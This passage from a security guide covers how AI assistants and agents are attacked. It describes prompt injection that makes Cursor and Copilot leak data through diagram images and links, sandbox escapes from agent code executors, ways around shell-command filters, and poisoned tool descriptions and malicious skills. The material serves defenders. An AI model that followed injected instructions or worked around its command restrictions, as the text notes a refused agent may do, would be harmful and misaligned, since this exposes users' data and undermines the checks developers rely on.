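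Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* reports a data leak through Mermaid diagrams in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Boxes in a diagram could contain images from outside servers, and Cursor fetched those images without asking the user. The researcher planted instructions in a comment in a source file and asked Cursor to explain the file. Cursor leaked stored details about the developer in one demonstration and secret keys from a configuration file in another. The diagram appeared with no visible sign that data was leaving.

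The researcher reported the flaw, CVE-2025-54132, on June 30, 2025. Cursor resolved it a week later and released the fix in version 1.3 on July 29, but the fix was incomplete. GCVE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025), a public vulnerability record, states that versions up to 1.6 were still open to bypasses the fix had not covered, and that version 1.7 closed them. An assessment attached to the record in October 2025 lists no known exploitation.

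Other products that contain Mermaid can inherit its weaknesses. Microsoft's advisory on the first Cursor flaw, which RedGem reproduces, says that updates to Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment, included changes to Mermaid that address the flaw. An application's owner therefore needs a list of all its renderers, including those the team didn't write.

Microsoft 365 Copilot could also leak data through a Mermaid diagram if the user clicked on it. The researcher Adam Logue hid instructions in an Excel document. According to a summary of his post on daily.dev, Copilot then fetched recent emails, encoded them and put the result in the link of a fake login button in a diagram. When the user clicked the button, the browser sent the data to the attacker's server. Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025) notes that a single click was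 enough.

Microsoft responded by removing interaction with dynamic content in rendered diagrams. This is a stronger remedy than blocking suspicious addresses, because a diagram without links has no address to check. Few readers will miss the links, since most people only want to look at a diagram. An application can go further by converting each diagram to a plain bitmap, in a renderer with no network access, before the browser receives it.

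The same reasoning applies to SVG, which is also used in phishing attachments because it can carry scripts and links. If the boiler firm loads its chart through an ordinary image element instead of pasting the SVG into the page, browsers draw the shapes but do not run the file's scripts or fetch other files it references.

### Encoding by context

No single defence covers scripts, automatic image requests and clicked links, so a chat interface needs several.

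| Defence | Script in the answer | Image that the browser requests | Link that the reader clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding HTML in the model's text | Blocks it | Markdown images still work | Markdown links still work |
| Sanitizing against an allowlist of elements | Blocks it | Blocks it only if the list leaves out images | Blocks it only if the list leaves out links |
| Checking addresses in the parsed tree | Blocks addresses that contain script | Limits it to approved addresses | Limits it to approved addresses |
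| Trusted Types | Stops the application's code from inserting unchecked markup | No effect | No effect |
| Strict CSP | Blocks it | Limits it to approved sources | No effect |

Encoding takes the least work of these, and *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) recommends doing it before rendering. For a Markdown answer, the application can first encode any HTML in the model's text, then let the Markdown parser add tags for headings, bold type and lists. The result then contains only the parser's tags.

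The right encoding depends on where the text ends up. *Using Unit Testing to Detect Sanitization Flaws* (2018) describes developers who encoded untrusted text for HTML and then put it inside an attribute containing JavaScript. The browser decodes the HTML before passing the text to the JavaScript interpreter, which removes the protection before the script runs. Text in that position needs to be encoded for JavaScript first and then for HTML, because the browser decodes the HTML first. The paper also describes code that applied both encodings in the wrong order. Keeping model output out of such places is usually simpler.

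A browser can also undo correct encoding later. In an example from *String Solving with Word Equations and Transducers* (2015), a program safely encodes a title and writes it into the page, then reads the title back from the page and uses it to build more markup. By then, the browser has decoded the title, so the text becomes active. The paper notes that the older attack behind this example no longer works in modern browsers, but programs that read text from a page and reuse it as markup can still make the same mistake.

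### How sanitizers and browsers disagree

An application that has to accept HTML from the model needs a sanitizer, because encoding would destroy the formatting. A good sanitizer parses the markup and keeps only the elements and attributes on an allowlist. Searching the text for script tags would fail for the same reasons that pattern filters fail on code, and it would also miss the many attributes that can hold scripts.

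Many websites use DOMPurify, an open-source library from the security company Cure53. In *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()*, Braun breaks the usual procedure into six steps. The library takes a string, parses it into a tree, removes unwanted parts and turns the tree back into a string. The application then has the browser parse this string again and insert the resulting tree into the page.

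The sanitizer's parse and the browser's second parse can produce different trees. The same characters can be markup inside one HTML element and plain text inside another. DOMPurify and most other sanitizers parse the string without its surrounding element, while the browser parses it inside that element. Turning a tree into text and back can also change its structure. Attackers can look for strings that are harmless in the first tree but contain an active script in the second. Security researchers call this mutation XSS, a parser differential in which both parsers may belong to the same browser.

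Two DOMPurify advisories from March 2026 show that the safety of sanitized HTML depends on the element around it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-0540* (2026) describes output that became dangerous inside some elements whose contents browsers treat as raw text. DOMPurify checked for such elements, but its list was missing five of them. Versions 3.3.2 and 2.5.9 fixed the problem. OSV's *GHSA-h8r8-wccr-v5f2* (2026) covers the more general case, in which an application reinserts sanitized HTML inside special wrapper elements.

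Several later advisories concern settings that stay in effect longer than they should. GitLab's *GHSA-vxr8-fq34-vvx9* (2026) reports that a shared copy of the library could keep applying one caller's policy after another part of the program had cleared the settings. OSV's *GHSA-cmwh-pvxp-8882* (2026) reports that version 3.4.7, which was meant to stop custom functions from permanently widening the allowlist, still allowed this through another setting. Cure53 considers a similar flaw, listed by stack.watch, an edge case outside the threats that DOMPurify is designed to handle.

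The library's flaws here all depend on something unusual in the surrounding application, such as the destination of the output, custom functions or a copy shared between callers. The developer of a chat interface can avoid most of that exposure by using the default settings, updating promptly and inserting the output straight into an ordinary container. The developer Hong points out that server-side JavaScript sanitizers come with their own HTML parsers, which may parse HTML slightly differently from browsers.

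The sanitizer should also run last. If it processes the Markdown source, the Markdown parser creates new markup after the check. If it runs before the component that draws diagrams, the finished diagram is never checked. Even a function that only turns web addresses into links should run before the sanitizer.

### The browsers' built-in sanitizer and Trusted Types

Browser makers have designed a sanitizer that avoids the second parse. A developer calls `setHTML` on the element that will hold the content, and the browser parses the string once in the context of that element, removes unsafe content and inserts the result. Braun, who worked on the specification, first wanted a function that returned a clean string. He and his colleagues abandoned the idea because a developer could insert the string somewhere other than the place it was sanitized for, so `setHTML` does not return a string.

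Older ways to insert markup remain available. WHATWG notes that assigning to `innerHTML`, the most common way, does not sanitize the markup by default, and neither do `document.write` or the new methods whose names end in `Unsafe`. A large application may contain hundreds of such uses, and one overlooked use that handles model output is enough to allow an injection.

Trusted Types is a browser feature that guards against unsafe calls that developers overlook. When a site enforces it, the browser rejects plain strings in methods that could insert active markup, unless they have passed through a developer-defined policy function. Reviewers can then check a few policies instead of every insertion. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* recommends using Trusted Types with `setHTML`, because a strict policy can allow `setHTML` and block unsafe alternatives.

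Sources disagree about which browsers support the Sanitizer API and Trusted Types. Firefox 148, released in February 2026, was the first browser to ship the standardized Sanitizer API. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* lists Chrome and Edge as supporting it from version 146, while Web Platform DX's *Sanitizer API* lists both as lacking it. Neither lists support in Safari. Can I use's *Trusted Types for DOM manipulation* lists Trusted Types as supported in Chrome, Edge and Safari 26 but off by default in Firefox 148, while Mozilla says Firefox 148 supports them. An application should therefore test at run time whether `setHTML` exists and, if it doesn't, fall back to DOMPurify and never to plain `innerHTML`.

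These features are meant to stop scripts. In Mozilla's example, the sanitizer's default settings remove an image along with the script attached to it. Developers can change which elements and attributes are permitted, and those who want images in answers will allow them again. The sanitizer will then let through an ordinary image even if its URL contains a customer's phone number.

### Limiting remote images and links

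The safest rule for a support tool is to allow no external images in its answers. If the firm needs pictures of boiler parts, the model can return a part number and the application can look up the picture in its own catalogue, so the model never writes an image address.

Where outside images are necessary, Reddy and Gujral suggest a signed media proxy. The application's server attaches a cryptographic signature and an expiry time to each image address it approves, and the proxy fetches only addresses with a valid signature. A model can write any address but cannot sign it. This protection fails if the application automatically signs every address in the model's answer.

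Links need rules too, because the reader's click sends the request. Reddy and Gujral recommend removing links to unapproved domains, following redirects before display, and stripping parameters, the part of an address after a question mark. Stripping parameters is not enough, because an address can also carry private text in its path, the part between the domain and the question mark. The boiler firm could allow only complete addresses from a list its staff maintain, so that the model could not add text to them.

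### Why a permitted domain can leak data

A Content Security Policy (CSP) acts as a second barrier, because the browser checks each request against the page's rules. These rules can limit where images load from and which addresses scripts may contact, and they can disable scripts, forms or embedded frames. Unlike a check on the model's text, CSP doesn't depend on how the answer was written, because an image leads to the same kind of request whether it comes from inline Markdown, labelled Markdown or a Mermaid diagram.

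Reddy and Gujral recommend blocking everything by default and disabling scripts wherever model output appears. Disabling scripts would break a chat page that runs its own, unless the output sits in a separate frame, isolated from the rest of the page. Adding such rules to an existing site is generally difficult. Mozilla, which started work on CSP in 2009, says that too few sites adopted it because it requires large design changes and continuous review by security experts. A team building a new chat interface can avoid much of that work by starting with strict rules.

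CSP would have stopped both EchoLeak and SearchLeak if the permitted domains had only served their own images. The browser refused to load an image from the attacker's server but allowed a request to a Microsoft service. EchoLeak used a Teams preview function that fetches any address it receives. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers also examined SharePoint, another permitted Microsoft service. SearchLeak used Bing's image search, which fetches an image from a given address to analyze it. In both attacks, Microsoft's servers then contacted the attacker's server and passed on the private text contained in the address.

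The browser applied its rules correctly both times. CSP limits where the browser sends a request but can't control what the receiving server does next, so the policy protected the data only if no service at the permitted domain forwarded it. This is hard to guarantee at a company the size of Microsoft, where different teams run many services under one domain. In SearchLeak, the policy permitted every address ending in bing.com, including the search engine's image feature.

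Before adding a domain to the allowlist, the owner should find out whether anything there fetches a URL on request, redirects visitors to a URL of their choice, or lets outsiders store files and read the access logs. Varonis advises checking existing lists for domains that fetch URLs on request. The best entry is a host that only serves the application's own static images. A network allowlist for a code sandbox needs the same checks.

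## Programs the model writes: checks on Python, JavaScript and shell commands

A browser limits what a web page can do, so a script on the boiler firm's support page can't open files on the clerk's computer. A Python runtime on a server applies no comparable limits. So if the firm's formula language proves too narrow and the assistant goes back to writing Python, a check on the program must prevent far more than a check on a written answer.

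### Agents that act by writing code

Some frameworks for building AI agents routinely run code that the model writes. One is smolagents, an open-source library from Hugging Face. In each step of its main agent's loop, the library sends the task to a model, extracts the Python code from the response, runs it, and adds the printed output to the model's next input. The loop ends when the code calls `final_answer`. The code can call tools such as web search as ordinary Python functions.

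In the more common design, which the boiler firm's calendar plugin uses, the model returns a tool's name and arguments in JSON, a structured format, and the application makes the call. Roucher (2026), in *smolagents 1.25.0*, reports that agents that write code instead need 30% fewer steps, and therefore 30% fewer calls to the model, and do better on difficult benchmarks. A program can repeat a call, filter the results and combine them without returning to the model each time. Williams (2025), in *Autonomous AI Agents*, a post for the security company NCC Group, describes an experiment of his in which the model wrote one short program that went through eleven services found by a network scan and asked another agent about each.

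Williams's first thought on reading about the design was that running a model's code without review "sounds risky". Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, part of the documentation for version 1.13.0 in 2025, said the same. By default, the agent ran the model's code in the developer's own environment. The documentation covered model errors, prompt injection and tampering with the model itself, which it described as very unlikely for well-known models from trusted providers.

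AG2's *Code Execution* describes a similar arrangement in another agent framework, whose agents extract code from messages and run it in a command shell or in Jupyter, an interactive Python environment. The shell and Jupyter can each run directly on the local machine or inside a Docker container, which separates a program from much of the machine it runs on.

### Checking Python before it runs

The simplest protection is a denylist. Docs.rs' *Module python_safety* describes a function that scans Python source for dangerous imports, built-in functions and attributes, and returns "true" if it finds none. The documentation calls the analysis heuristic. "True" means that nothing in the program matched the author's list, but a developer who sees only that word may conclude that the program is safe. Python code can reach a listed function in several ways, such as importing it under another name,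 finding it inside a different module, or assembling its name from pieces at run time.

An allowlist over the syntax tree is stricter. It might permit numbers, arithmetic, assignments and calls to a few named functions, and refuse everything else. A list that short leaves the firm with little more than its formula language. Developers soon want to add attribute access, the dot in `readings.append(x)`, because ordinary Python uses it constantly. As with `do x` in Chime, the tree contains a name but not the object the program will get, and whether the next step is safe depends on that object.

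After either check, the application passes the approved program to the normal Python runtime, which executes whatever code it contains. A restricted interpreter instead runs the program itself and can block any step as it comes up. Because it has access to the actual objects, it works like the monitors described earlier.

### How smolagents evaluates a program

The restricted interpreter in smolagents, `LocalPythonExecutor`, parses the program into a syntax tree and executes the tree one node at a time, using its own code for each kind of node. For the line `total = sum(readings)`, it looks up `sum` and `readings` among the names available to the program, calls the function, and stores the result under `total`. It checks and runs the same tree, so the program can't be parsed one way for the check and another way for the run.

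According to Hugging Face's documentation, the executor lets a program import only modules on an allowlist. Williams says the list contains eleven by default, for things like mathematics, dates and text patterns. If the executor has no code for an operation, it raises an error instead of passing the operation to ordinary Python. It also counts operations to prevent endless loops. In the documentation's example, it halts a loop after a million iterations.

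The executor also has a rule for modules that contain other modules. Python's `random` module is on the allowlist, but it holds a reference to `os`, the module that controls the operating system. The executor refuses any program that tries to follow that reference. The developers therefore knew early on that a permitted module could lead to a forbidden one, and the vulnerabilities researchers found later were other routes of the same kind.

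### From permitted objects to forbidden ones

Nearly everything in a Python process is an object, and most objects refer to others. A module refers to the modules it has imported, and a number or list refers to its type, which has its own attributes. Let S be the set of objects a program starts with, including its tools and the permitted functions and modules. Let R(S) be everything the program can reach from S by reading attributes, calling functions and repeating this on the results any number of times. Let D be the set of dangerous objects, such as functions that start other programs. The restriction holds only if R(S) and D have no objects in common.

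An import allowlist specifies S, but safety depends on R(S), which nobody writes down and which can grow whenever a developer permits another library or installs a new version of one already permitted. In practice, the executor's developers have to find the routes from R(S) to D and block them one at a time, which amounts to keeping a denylist behind the import allowlist.

The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* describes one such route. The executor checked code before and during the run, but attackers could still use permitted modules and functions to run any code on the host (the machine and programs outside the sandbox). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.9 out of 10 and lists every release up to 1.16.1 as affected. Version 1.17.0 fixed it.

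Miggo's *CVE 2025 5120*, a security vendor's analysis of the patch, identifies two mistakes. First, the executor gave programs the original version of a Python function that fetches an attribute by its name, given as text. Programs could use it to get objects that the executor would have refused to return through dot notation. Second, the executor checked only the final value of each expression, so an expression could do something forbidden partway through and still pass if it ended in a harmless list of numbers. The patch removed that check and wrapped the functions so that the executor examines what each one returns before the program can use it.

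The next flaw involved "dunder" attributes, special attributes whose names begin and end with two underscores. Python uses them to expose the inner workings of objects. NVD's *CVE-2025-9959 Detail* (2025) says that the executor validated them incompletely, and that an attacker needs a prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code. That requirement offers the boiler firm little protection, because its assistant reads email from strangers all day. GCVE's *Sandbox escape in smolagents Local Python execution environment via dunder attributes* (2025) lists versions before 1.21.0 as affected, and an assessment attached to it records no known exploitation.

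In March 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* reported that the repair was incomplete. The entry concerns a development version of 1.25.0 and names the parts of the executor that handle function calls, `with` blocks, and combined assignments such as `total += reading`. It says that the exploit is public and that Hugging Face did not respond when contacted. The severity score, a moderate 5.3, isn't comparable with the 9.9 above because a different organisation assigned it on a newer scale.

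The list of affected parts shows a weakness of evaluating Python node by node. `total += reading` can call a function, because Python lets an object's type define what `+=` does. A rule about function calls therefore has to cover `+=` and every other construct that can call a function without the usual brackets. Python has dozens of kinds of node, and the executor has separate code for each kind it supports, so one missing check is enough for an escape.

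### What Hugging Face now says about the executor

The 1.13.0 documentation described the executor as "a first layer of security". Hugging Face wrote that it had used the executor for many purposes without seeing any damage, but called it "certainly not watertight" and recommended a remote sandbox as a precaution. In a post announcing that the executor now inspected return values, Hugging Face promised fewer accidents but warned that local execution is "NEVER 100% safe".

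More recent documentation is blunter about the executor's limits. Roucher's description of version 1.25.0, released in May 2026, calls the executor's restrictions best-effort mitigations that attackers can bypass, and tells developers not to run untrusted code in the executor or treat it as a security boundary. Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, the reference for version 1.26.0, also says the executor is not a security sandbox. Snyk's *smolagents@1.26.0* still lists that version as vulnerable to code injection through the executor.

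These statements settle an ambiguity in the vulnerability records. In its entry for CVE-2025-5120, NVD says the flaw undermined "the core security boundary". If the executor isn't a security boundary, another escape may be a bug worth fixing, but it doesn't violate a security guarantee. Developers still have to notice the change. In version 1.13.0, agents ran code locally by default, and the quick demonstration for 1.25.0 creates an agent without choosing a sandbox. Someone who copies that demonstration and connects the agent to a mailbox is doing what a warning further down the page forbids.

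Running the code on another machine removes the shared runtime, but the results still have to come back. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* includes a 2025 flaw in the library's remote executor. Pickle data can carry instructions that run when a program loads it, and the executor parsed this data without proper validation, which allowed attackers to run code. The current executor exchanges only JSON by default. Hugging Face advises developers to enable pickle only if they fully trust the environment where the code runs, a condition that an environment set up for untrusted code can hardly meet.

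### Libraries with more power than the task needs

Not every failure requires a clever route through Python's objects. Sometimes the developer simply permits a library that does more than the task requires.

Data-analysis libraries are a common example. pandas and numpy, the standard Python libraries for tables and numerical arrays, can read and write files so that analysts can load and save data. Williams prompted an agent that was allowed to import them, and the model wrote code that read existing files and created new ones using only the permitted libraries, though not every time. If an attacker can make the agent overwrite its own source code, the new code runs the next time someone starts the agent, outside the executor and its restrictions. Williams took the list of permitted libraries from Hugging Face's course on agents, which had more than 100,000 sign-ups and gave no warning about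 them.

Network libraries raise the same problem. Miggo's *CVE 2026 2654* concerns `requests`, which Python programmers use to contact web servers. If a developer adds it to the allowlist, the executor doesn't restrict which addresses a program can contact, so an attacker could make the agent's server send requests to internal systems that outsiders can't reach. Miggo calls this a design weakness with no single faulty line. The developer did choose to allow network access, but probably wanted to allow only one weather service or one price list, and an allowlist of whole libraries can't express that limit.

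Even a library that only processes images can cause trouble. Hugging Face's documentation describes a program that saves 10,000 pictures in a loop and fills the disk. The executor allows this because the program imports only permitted code and stays far below the limit on operations.

Williams recommends using the generated program only for logic, arithmetic, text handling and calls to tools, and writing a specific tool for each contact with the outside world. The boiler firm could provide a function that takes a customer number and a year and returns twelve meter readings. Such a function is a capability, meaning a specific, limited permission given to code. The program can then total the readings without pandas, file access or a database password. The function runs with full powers outside the restricted language, so its author has to check the arguments as carefully as input from a web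 form. It must also refuse requests for customers whose records the clerk isn't entitled to see.

### JavaScript sandboxes and automation platforms

JavaScript has the same problem. The library vm2 ran untrusted JavaScript inside Node.js, the most common runtime for JavaScript on servers. The untrusted code shared a process with the application, and vm2 wrapped objects that passed between them in proxies, stand-ins that can check each use. This only worked if vm2 wrapped every object, and researchers kept finding ones it had missed, including errors that the runtime created outside the sandbox. In July 2023, the maintainer, Patrik Šimek, discontinued the project and pointed users to isolated-vm, which gives the code a separate JavaScript memory.

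Development of vm2 later resumed, and more escapes followed. Version 3.10.2, released in January 2026, fixed CVE-2026-22709, which involved promises, the objects JavaScript uses for results that will arrive later. The library cleaned up what passed through its own kind of promise, but not through a different kind that some functions returned. As with the smolagents repair that left out combined assignments, the developers had the right rule but applied it in too few places.

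n8n, a platform for automating office work, lets users connect services and write short JavaScript expressions that transform data between steps. In December 2025, it patched CVE-2025-68613. Expressions written by logged-in users could run without enough isolation from the underlying runtime, so somebody allowed only to edit a workflow could take over the server. Two months later, n8n had to patch CVE-2026-25049, which covered ways around the first fix. In both cases people wrote the code, but a model's code would have had the same openings. n8n 2.0 runs users' longer code steps in separate processes by default.

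Restrictions inside a shared runtime keep failing partly because the application itself has to open files and connect to databases, so the dangerous functions are already in the same memory as the untrusted code. Language designers have also deliberately made objects easy to inspect, to help with debugging and testing. Each new language feature may add another route to those functions that the sandbox's author has to find and block.

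The best reason to use such sandboxes is that they are fast and simple to install, since the code starts immediately and can share objects with the application. Some languages are designed to be embedded this way, with no built-in access to files or networks, and their R(S) starts out small. General-purpose Python and JavaScript are poor candidates because someone has to remove the dangerous parts afterwards. An operating-system boundary also needs careful setup, but it gives the defender a narrower set of requests to control.

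### Why shell commands are hard to match

Coding agents such as Cursor propose shell commands to search a project, run its tests or install packages. Developers soon tire of approving each command, so many of these products can run some automatically. The simplest way to choose which ones is to compare each command's text with a list.

A denylist names the commands that always need approval, such as the command for deleting files. But the shell rewrites a line before running it, for example by removing quotation marks, filling in stored values, and replacing parts of the line with the output of other commands. The name of the command that runs may therefore never appear in the text that the filter checked. A filter that repeated the rewriting could still parse the line differently from the shell, and some of the values don't exist until the command runs.

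Even a filter that always recognizes the deletion command leaves other ways to lose a file. A program can overwrite the file with nothing, or a version-control tool can restore the project to a state in which the file didn't exist. A developer who bans a command usually wants to prevent an outcome, and a list of command names doesn't cover every way to cause it. Even without an attack, an agent that is refused while cleaning up a folder may well find another method, because it is supposed to find ways to finish the task.

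Permitted programs can also start others. Text editors, search tools, build systems and package managers have options for this, and developers use them every day. A harmful action may also be spread over several steps. For example, an agent can write a script into the project with its file-editing tool, then run it with a command that looks routine. Neither step contains anything on the list.

In July 2025, the security firm Backslash Security reported several ways around the denylist that Cursor used when running commands automatically. Cursor told the firm it would drop the denylist in version 1.3. This was better than adding the reported variants to the list, which would have left users relying on the same method until somebody found another.

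With an allowlist, an unfamiliar spelling only leads to a request for approval, but the entries have to be narrow. Permitting a program by name also permits all its options, which is how many of Li's inspection-tool cases passed. Permission to run a project's tests is broader still, because the agent can usually edit those tests and so run any program it can write.

Before version 2.3, Cursor let some commands built into the shell run without being on its allowlist and without the developer's approval (CVE-2026-22708). These commands could change environment variables, the stored settings that many programs read when they start. An injected instruction could use them to change how a trusted command behaved later, so the developer would approve the usual text and get a different result. This is another example of the context gap, made harder to handle because the agent itself had changed the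 context.

Li's ShellPlan, described earlier, avoids the problems with options and rewriting by checking each program's arguments and starting it without a shell. Tests and builds run the project's own code, so the developer has to rely on the sandbox around them.

### The case for keeping the checks

These checks are still worth having despite their many failures, because most programs that a model writes come from ordinary requests and nobody has tampered with them. When such a program is harmful, the harm is usually obvious enough for a simple rule to catch. Hugging Face reports that models have occasionally attempted dangerous operations while trying to be helpful. A rule that refuses unlisted imports stops many of these mistakes before they do damage, and a limit on operations ends a loop that would otherwise occupy the server for hours.

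Few studies measure how much harm such checks prevent. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers and classed only three (3.5%) as research on the security of code execution.

Command matching also reduces the number of approval requests. If a narrow allowlist lets an agent list files and read source code without asking, the developer may read the remaining requests more carefully. Someone who has approved forty harmless commands in an hour is unlikely to study the next one. This benefit disappears if developers widen the list every time a request annoys them, so a product should make it easier to permit one exact command than to permit everything a program can do.

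Refusals can also help detect attacks. The smolagents executor reports the line that failed and the rule that stopped it, such as a ban on imports outside the permitted list. A program for adding up meter readings doesn't need to import a networking library, so a refusal for that import may be the first sign that a customer's email contains instructions for the model. The firm should also keep the programs that passed, together with the text the model had read, because a successful attack won't appear among the refusals.

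Strict checks also reject useful programs, so developers are under constant pressure to loosen them. The course that permitted pandas did so to avoid writing separate tools. A developer who loosens the import rule for an afternoon's analysis risks much less if the program already runs in a sandbox with no customer files or network connection.

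## Plugins, skills and tool servers: what review sees and what runs

The model writes each program seconds before it runs, so nobody at the boiler firm can read it in advance. The calendar plugin's author finished it before the firm installed it, so a reviewer could spend a week reading the code and trying it on a spare machine. But months may pass between that review and a particular booking, and even a perfect review doesn't cover parts of the plugin that other people change in the meantime.

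### From the author to the clerk's machine

A plugin's author usually keeps the source code in a folder called a repository. A version-control system such as Git records the folder's history as a series of saved states called commits. The author offers the plugin through a marketplace, which may hold a copy of the files or only a catalogue entry that links to the repository. The marketplace and the firm may each review the plugin. When the firm installs it, the AI application downloads the files, and it may later download newer ones without asking. During use, the application adds the plugin's descriptions to the model's input and runs the plugin's code when the model calls it.

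| Stage | What a reviewer can read | What may run instead |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Source code in the repository | A package that the author built from other code |
| Listing | The marketplace's description | Files that do not match the description |
| Installation | The plugin's own files | Further programs that the plugin downloads |
| Update | The version on the day of the review | A later version |
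| Use | Tool descriptions and any local code | New descriptions, or code on the publisher's servers |

Most of these problems are older than AI. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) points out that MCP servers, skills and plugins reach users through the same registries as ordinary software, including npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. They are therefore vulnerable to stolen maintainer accounts, malicious uploads and "manifest confusion", where the registry displays different details from those inside the package.

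OX Security, which sells software-security tools, reports that nine of eleven marketplaces for MCP servers accepted a malicious test server without review, and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

### Code that runs at installation or on someone else's server

Package managers often let a package run its own code during installation, for example to compile a component. Python also runs part of a package's code when a program imports it. Malicious code in either place acts before the model has called the plugin, so a warning on first use comes too late. A reviewer who installs a plugin on a work computer to inspect it may run that code before reading it. It is safer to download the package without installing it, read the installation scripts, and do any trial installation in a sandbox.

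A skill can bring in outside code without an installation script. Koi's *ClawHavoc* describes 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw assistant. Of these, 335 belonged to one campaign and used nearly identical tactics. Their documentation looked professional, but its prerequisites section told the reader to install another program first. A scanner could read every file in such a skill without finding the harmful program, and many legitimate skills have prerequisites too.

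The outside material can also be another skill. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) warns that a harmless-looking skill can contain instructions for an agent to download a second, openly malicious one. A scanner could follow the link and inspect the download, but whoever controls the site can replace the file after the scan.

With a remote MCP server, the firm never receives the code, because the calendar's publisher runs the program on its own machines and the firm's application sends it requests over the internet. A reviewer can read the tool descriptions and try some calls, but the publisher can change the program an hour later or have it respond differently to one customer. Even if the source code is public, nobody outside the publisher's company can confirm that the server runs it. In an OX Security study summarised by Infosecurity Magazine, 67% of the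 MCP servers counted ran on infrastructure that their publishers controlled. The researchers could identify a source owner for only 70%, compared with 93% of npm packages.

### Tool descriptions as instructions to the model

An MCP server also supplies text that no conventional interpreter runs. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) describes how this text reaches the model. The user adds a server to a configuration file, and the application asks the server for the names, parameters and descriptions of its tools. The application combines these with the details of other servers' tools in one list and sends it to the model with the user's request.

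Tool poisoning means putting instructions for the model into a tool's description or other text the tool supplies. Suppose the boiler firm adds a second plugin that looks up spare parts, and its description tells the model to include the customer's details in every search. The model then sends private data with each search, and the plugin's publisher can read it in the server's logs. The plugin's code only receives searches and returns part numbers, so a scanner that reads only code would find nothing wrong.

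The shared list makes this worse because the model receives the parts plugin's description even when the clerk only wants to book a visit, so a poisoned description can affect how the model uses the calendar. The clerk may see only the tools' names. A reviewer who checks the plugins one at a time would miss an instruction that is harmful only in combination with another tool.

OX Security's study *Plug and Pray* analysed 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Of the MCP servers it flagged, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% contained code that ran at installation or import. Of the skills it flagged, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% contained code that ran at installation or import, and 44% contained instructions for agents to send data out.

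These percentages are shares of what OX Security flagged, so they don't mean that a fifth of all MCP servers are poisoned. They also depend on what its scanners look for, and the company sells products for the problem it describes. Island, another vendor, estimates in *Your AI Can Be Given Secret Instructions in Plain English* that about 3.3% of all MCP server builds show some sign of manipulative instructions or output. About one server in 123 returned terminal sequences that could hide or alter what a person sees on screen.

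The 0% for skills is partly due to their format. Installing a skill usually means copying a folder, so its code doesn't run until the model follows the instructions inside. Prompt injection is also hard to define for skills, because a skill's purpose is to tell the model what to do. A scanner has to judge whether an instruction serves the user, which can depend on what the user wanted.

### How many malicious skills there are

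Estimates of how many skills are unsafe vary widely because researchers count different things. *ToxicSkills*, by the security vendor Snyk, reports that 1,467 skills, or 36.82% of those it examined, had at least one security flaw. These flaws range from passwords left in the files to unsafe handling of outside content, and many are probably honest mistakes. Snyk's human reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads. Straiker, another vendor, summarises the same audit as finding prompt injection in roughly a third of the skills, which makes them sound far more hostile than a count of all flaws does.

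The attention study found a much smaller share of deliberate, concealed attacks. Among 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, its detector identified 82 "hidden malicious skills", or about one in 1,650, which wrap a harmful function in something that looks legitimate. This count is a minimum because the detector may have missed others, and it excludes skills that state their purpose openly. Many flagged skills contained words such as "malicious" or "stealer", and some were tools for professional security testers, whose legitimacy depends on who uses them.

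Marketplaces and researchers use several kinds of scanner. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) benchmarks two of them. Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor uses fixed rules to find malicious patterns in open-source packages. Cisco's Skill Scanner combines known signatures with an analysis of the code's behaviour, and the paper tests it with and without an optional language model that judges meaning. The scanners in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) also combine language-model judges with fixed rules. They check for eight categories of threat derived from a manual review of hundreds of skills.

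These scanners often disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares ClawHub's own moderation verdicts with the results of three independent scanners: VirusTotal, which checks files for known malware; a static code analyzer; and SkillSpector, which also uses a language model. They can disagree because a malware scanner has little to detect in a skill whose only fault is a sentence in its instructions. A marketplace that displays a single green badge hides this disagreement from the people who rely on it.

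*Context Matters* (2026) compares scanner reports from several marketplaces. It treats the results as alerts, not verdicts, because there is no reliable collection of skills known to be malicious or benign for the whole ecosystem. Researchers can't say what fraction of a marketplace's malicious skills a scanner catches without knowing how many there are.

They can build smaller test sets, though good examples are scarce. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) started with 257 samples from two earlier collections. Removing duplicates and inaccessible samples left 117 malicious skills, and the study added 117 harmless ones. Even distinct samples can come from one attacker, as Koi's 335 nearly identical skills show. A scanner that recognised their shared template would have caught 98% of Koi's collection, but that would be weak evidence that it could catch a new kind of attack.

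Testing on an even split of harmful and harmless skills also makes a scanner's alerts look more reliable than they would be where harmful skills are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 99% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On the set of 234, it would raise about 116 correct alerts and one false one. If the 134,934 marketplace skills contained only the 82 hidden attacks, it would catch 81 of them but also flag about 1,350 harmless skills. About 94% of its alerts would then be false, and reviewers might start approving flagged skills without checking them.

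### What a pinned version is supposed to guarantee

Even when reviewers judge a plugin correctly, its author may change it the next day. Marketplaces deal with this by pinning each plugin to the commit that was reviewed. Git identifies each commit by a hash, usually 40 characters long, computed from the commit's contents and history, so changing one character of the code produces a different hash. A marketplace that records the reviewed commit's hash can tell every customer's application exactly which code to install, even if the author later changes the repository. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), GitHub's documentation for its Copilot command-line tool describes pinned installations as immune to later changes in the repository's branches.

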